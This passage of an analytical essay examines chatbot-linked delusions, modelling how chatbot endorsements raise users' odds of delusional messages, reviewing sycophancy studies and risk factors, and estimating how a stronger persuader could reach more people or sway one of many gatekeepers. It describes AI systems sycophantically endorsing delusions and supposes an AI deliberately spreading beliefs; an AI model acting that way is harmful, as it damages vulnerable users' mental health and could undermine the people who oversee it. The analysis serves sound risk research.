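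Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to estimate who influenced whom. In simplified form, their model gives the log-odds that a user's next message will express a delusion as

α + β₁*z*₁ + β₂*z*₂,

where *z*₁ builds up with each delusional message from the chatbot, *z*₂ builds up with each one from the user, and both fade as the conversation continues. For a typical user, α is −2.98, which means about a 5% chance when there have been no recent delusional messages. The chatbot's coefficient, β₁, is 1.25. At full strength, one delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds by *e*^1.25, or about 3.5, and raises the chance to 15%.

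Users influenced the chatbot much more strongly than it influenced them, but their influence faded within a turn or two, while the chatbot's lasted somewhat longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest total effect on the conversation, because once it had endorsed a delusion it tended to keep doing so. A model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fitted the logs much worse than one in which it did. This is evidence of a feedback loop but doesn't prove one, because something outside the conversation, such as lack of sleep, could have been driving both sides.

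Both studies examined only people who had come to harm. Many millions of other people have used the same agreeable chatbots, and very few of them seem to have become delusional, so sycophancy can't be the whole explanation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to those with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways that characterise such spirals.

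The likely risk factors are a history of psychosis or early signs of it, lack of sleep, stimulants and other drugs, isolation, and very heavy use. Isolation is hard to interpret because delusions can cause it as well as result from it. Only 5.9% of the reports collected by Morrin and colleagues mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but friends and relatives weren't asked about past diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, 8.4% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, and 55% mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis.

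### One in a thousand

Suppose a persuader drastically affects one person in a thousand. It is far from having an exploit that works on everyone, since 99.9% of people are unaffected. But if it talks to a billion people, it still affects a million of them.

Against one named gatekeeper, the persuader has only a 0.1% chance. But if any of 3,000 people would do, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is

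1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An ordinary experiment could easily miss a susceptibility that affects one person in 1,000, because a trial of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody who is susceptible (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

As far as anyone knows, the chatbots in these cases weren't pursuing a goal of their own. The delusions grew largely out of what users brought to the conversation, such as a theory of physics, a romance or a sense of mission. A persuader who wanted to spread a particular belief this way would have to look for people already inclined toward it, because the method mostly amplifies beliefs people already have.

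### Would a stronger persuader reach more people?

A more capable persuader might affect more people, or it might only find the same susceptible people sooner. Which of these happens depends partly on whether susceptibility is a matter of degree. Hypnosis researchers are debating this when they argue over whether the distribution of hypnotizability scores has one peak or two.

If susceptibility follows a bell curve and today's chatbots affect only the most susceptible one in a thousand people, the threshold for being affected is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The table shows what happens if a stronger persuader lowers that threshold.

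| Threshold lowered by | Share of people affected |
|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 5.1 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation multiplies the number of people affected by 18, but the persuader has to lower it by more than five standard deviations to reach nearly everyone. If instead one person in a thousand is susceptible and the rest are not, a stronger persuader gains nothing once it has found all the susceptible people.

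Psychiatrists have reasons to expect the second result. Psychosis often begins when something stressful happens to an already vulnerable person, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. The trigger might be a strong drug, a break-up or the loss of a job, and a chatbot could be another. Many researchers doubt that AI causes delusions in people who weren't already vulnerable, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report on a review by Morrin. Vulnerable people may also find chatbots on their own, since those at higher risk in Buck and Maheux's survey were more than twice as likely to use them several times a day.

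But vulnerability to psychosis doesn't seem to be all or nothing. Mild and passing symptoms are much more common than severe ones, and 28% of the young adults in that survey scored above the cut-off for elevated risk. A high score only means that someone should be properly assessed, but it suggests that many people fall between the clearly vulnerable and the clearly safe. The Pokémon broadcast affected only a small part of the photosensitive audience, so a harsher sequence of flashes would probably have affected more of it. In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing suggests that sycophancy may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then.

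The affected minority therefore seems likely to grow somewhat, especially if a persuader tried to cause delusions, which today's chatbots apparently don't. It is much less likely to grow to include nearly everyone. Flattery that draws one person in may make another suspicious, whereas the bell curve rests on the assumption that greater pressure moves everyone closer to the threshold.

The number of patients with no previous illness doesn't show whether chatbots are affecting new kinds of people, because first episodes would be common either way. At Vanderbilt, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode. Three-quarters of the Pokémon seizures were also first seizures, though probably in children who had been photosensitive all along.

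The number of new cases over many years would be more informative. If chatbots only bring illness forward, new cases should rise at first and later fall below their old level, because some people who would have become ill later already have. If chatbots make more people ill, the number should stay high. The count would have to include every new case of psychosis, whether or not anyone recorded that the patient used a chatbot.
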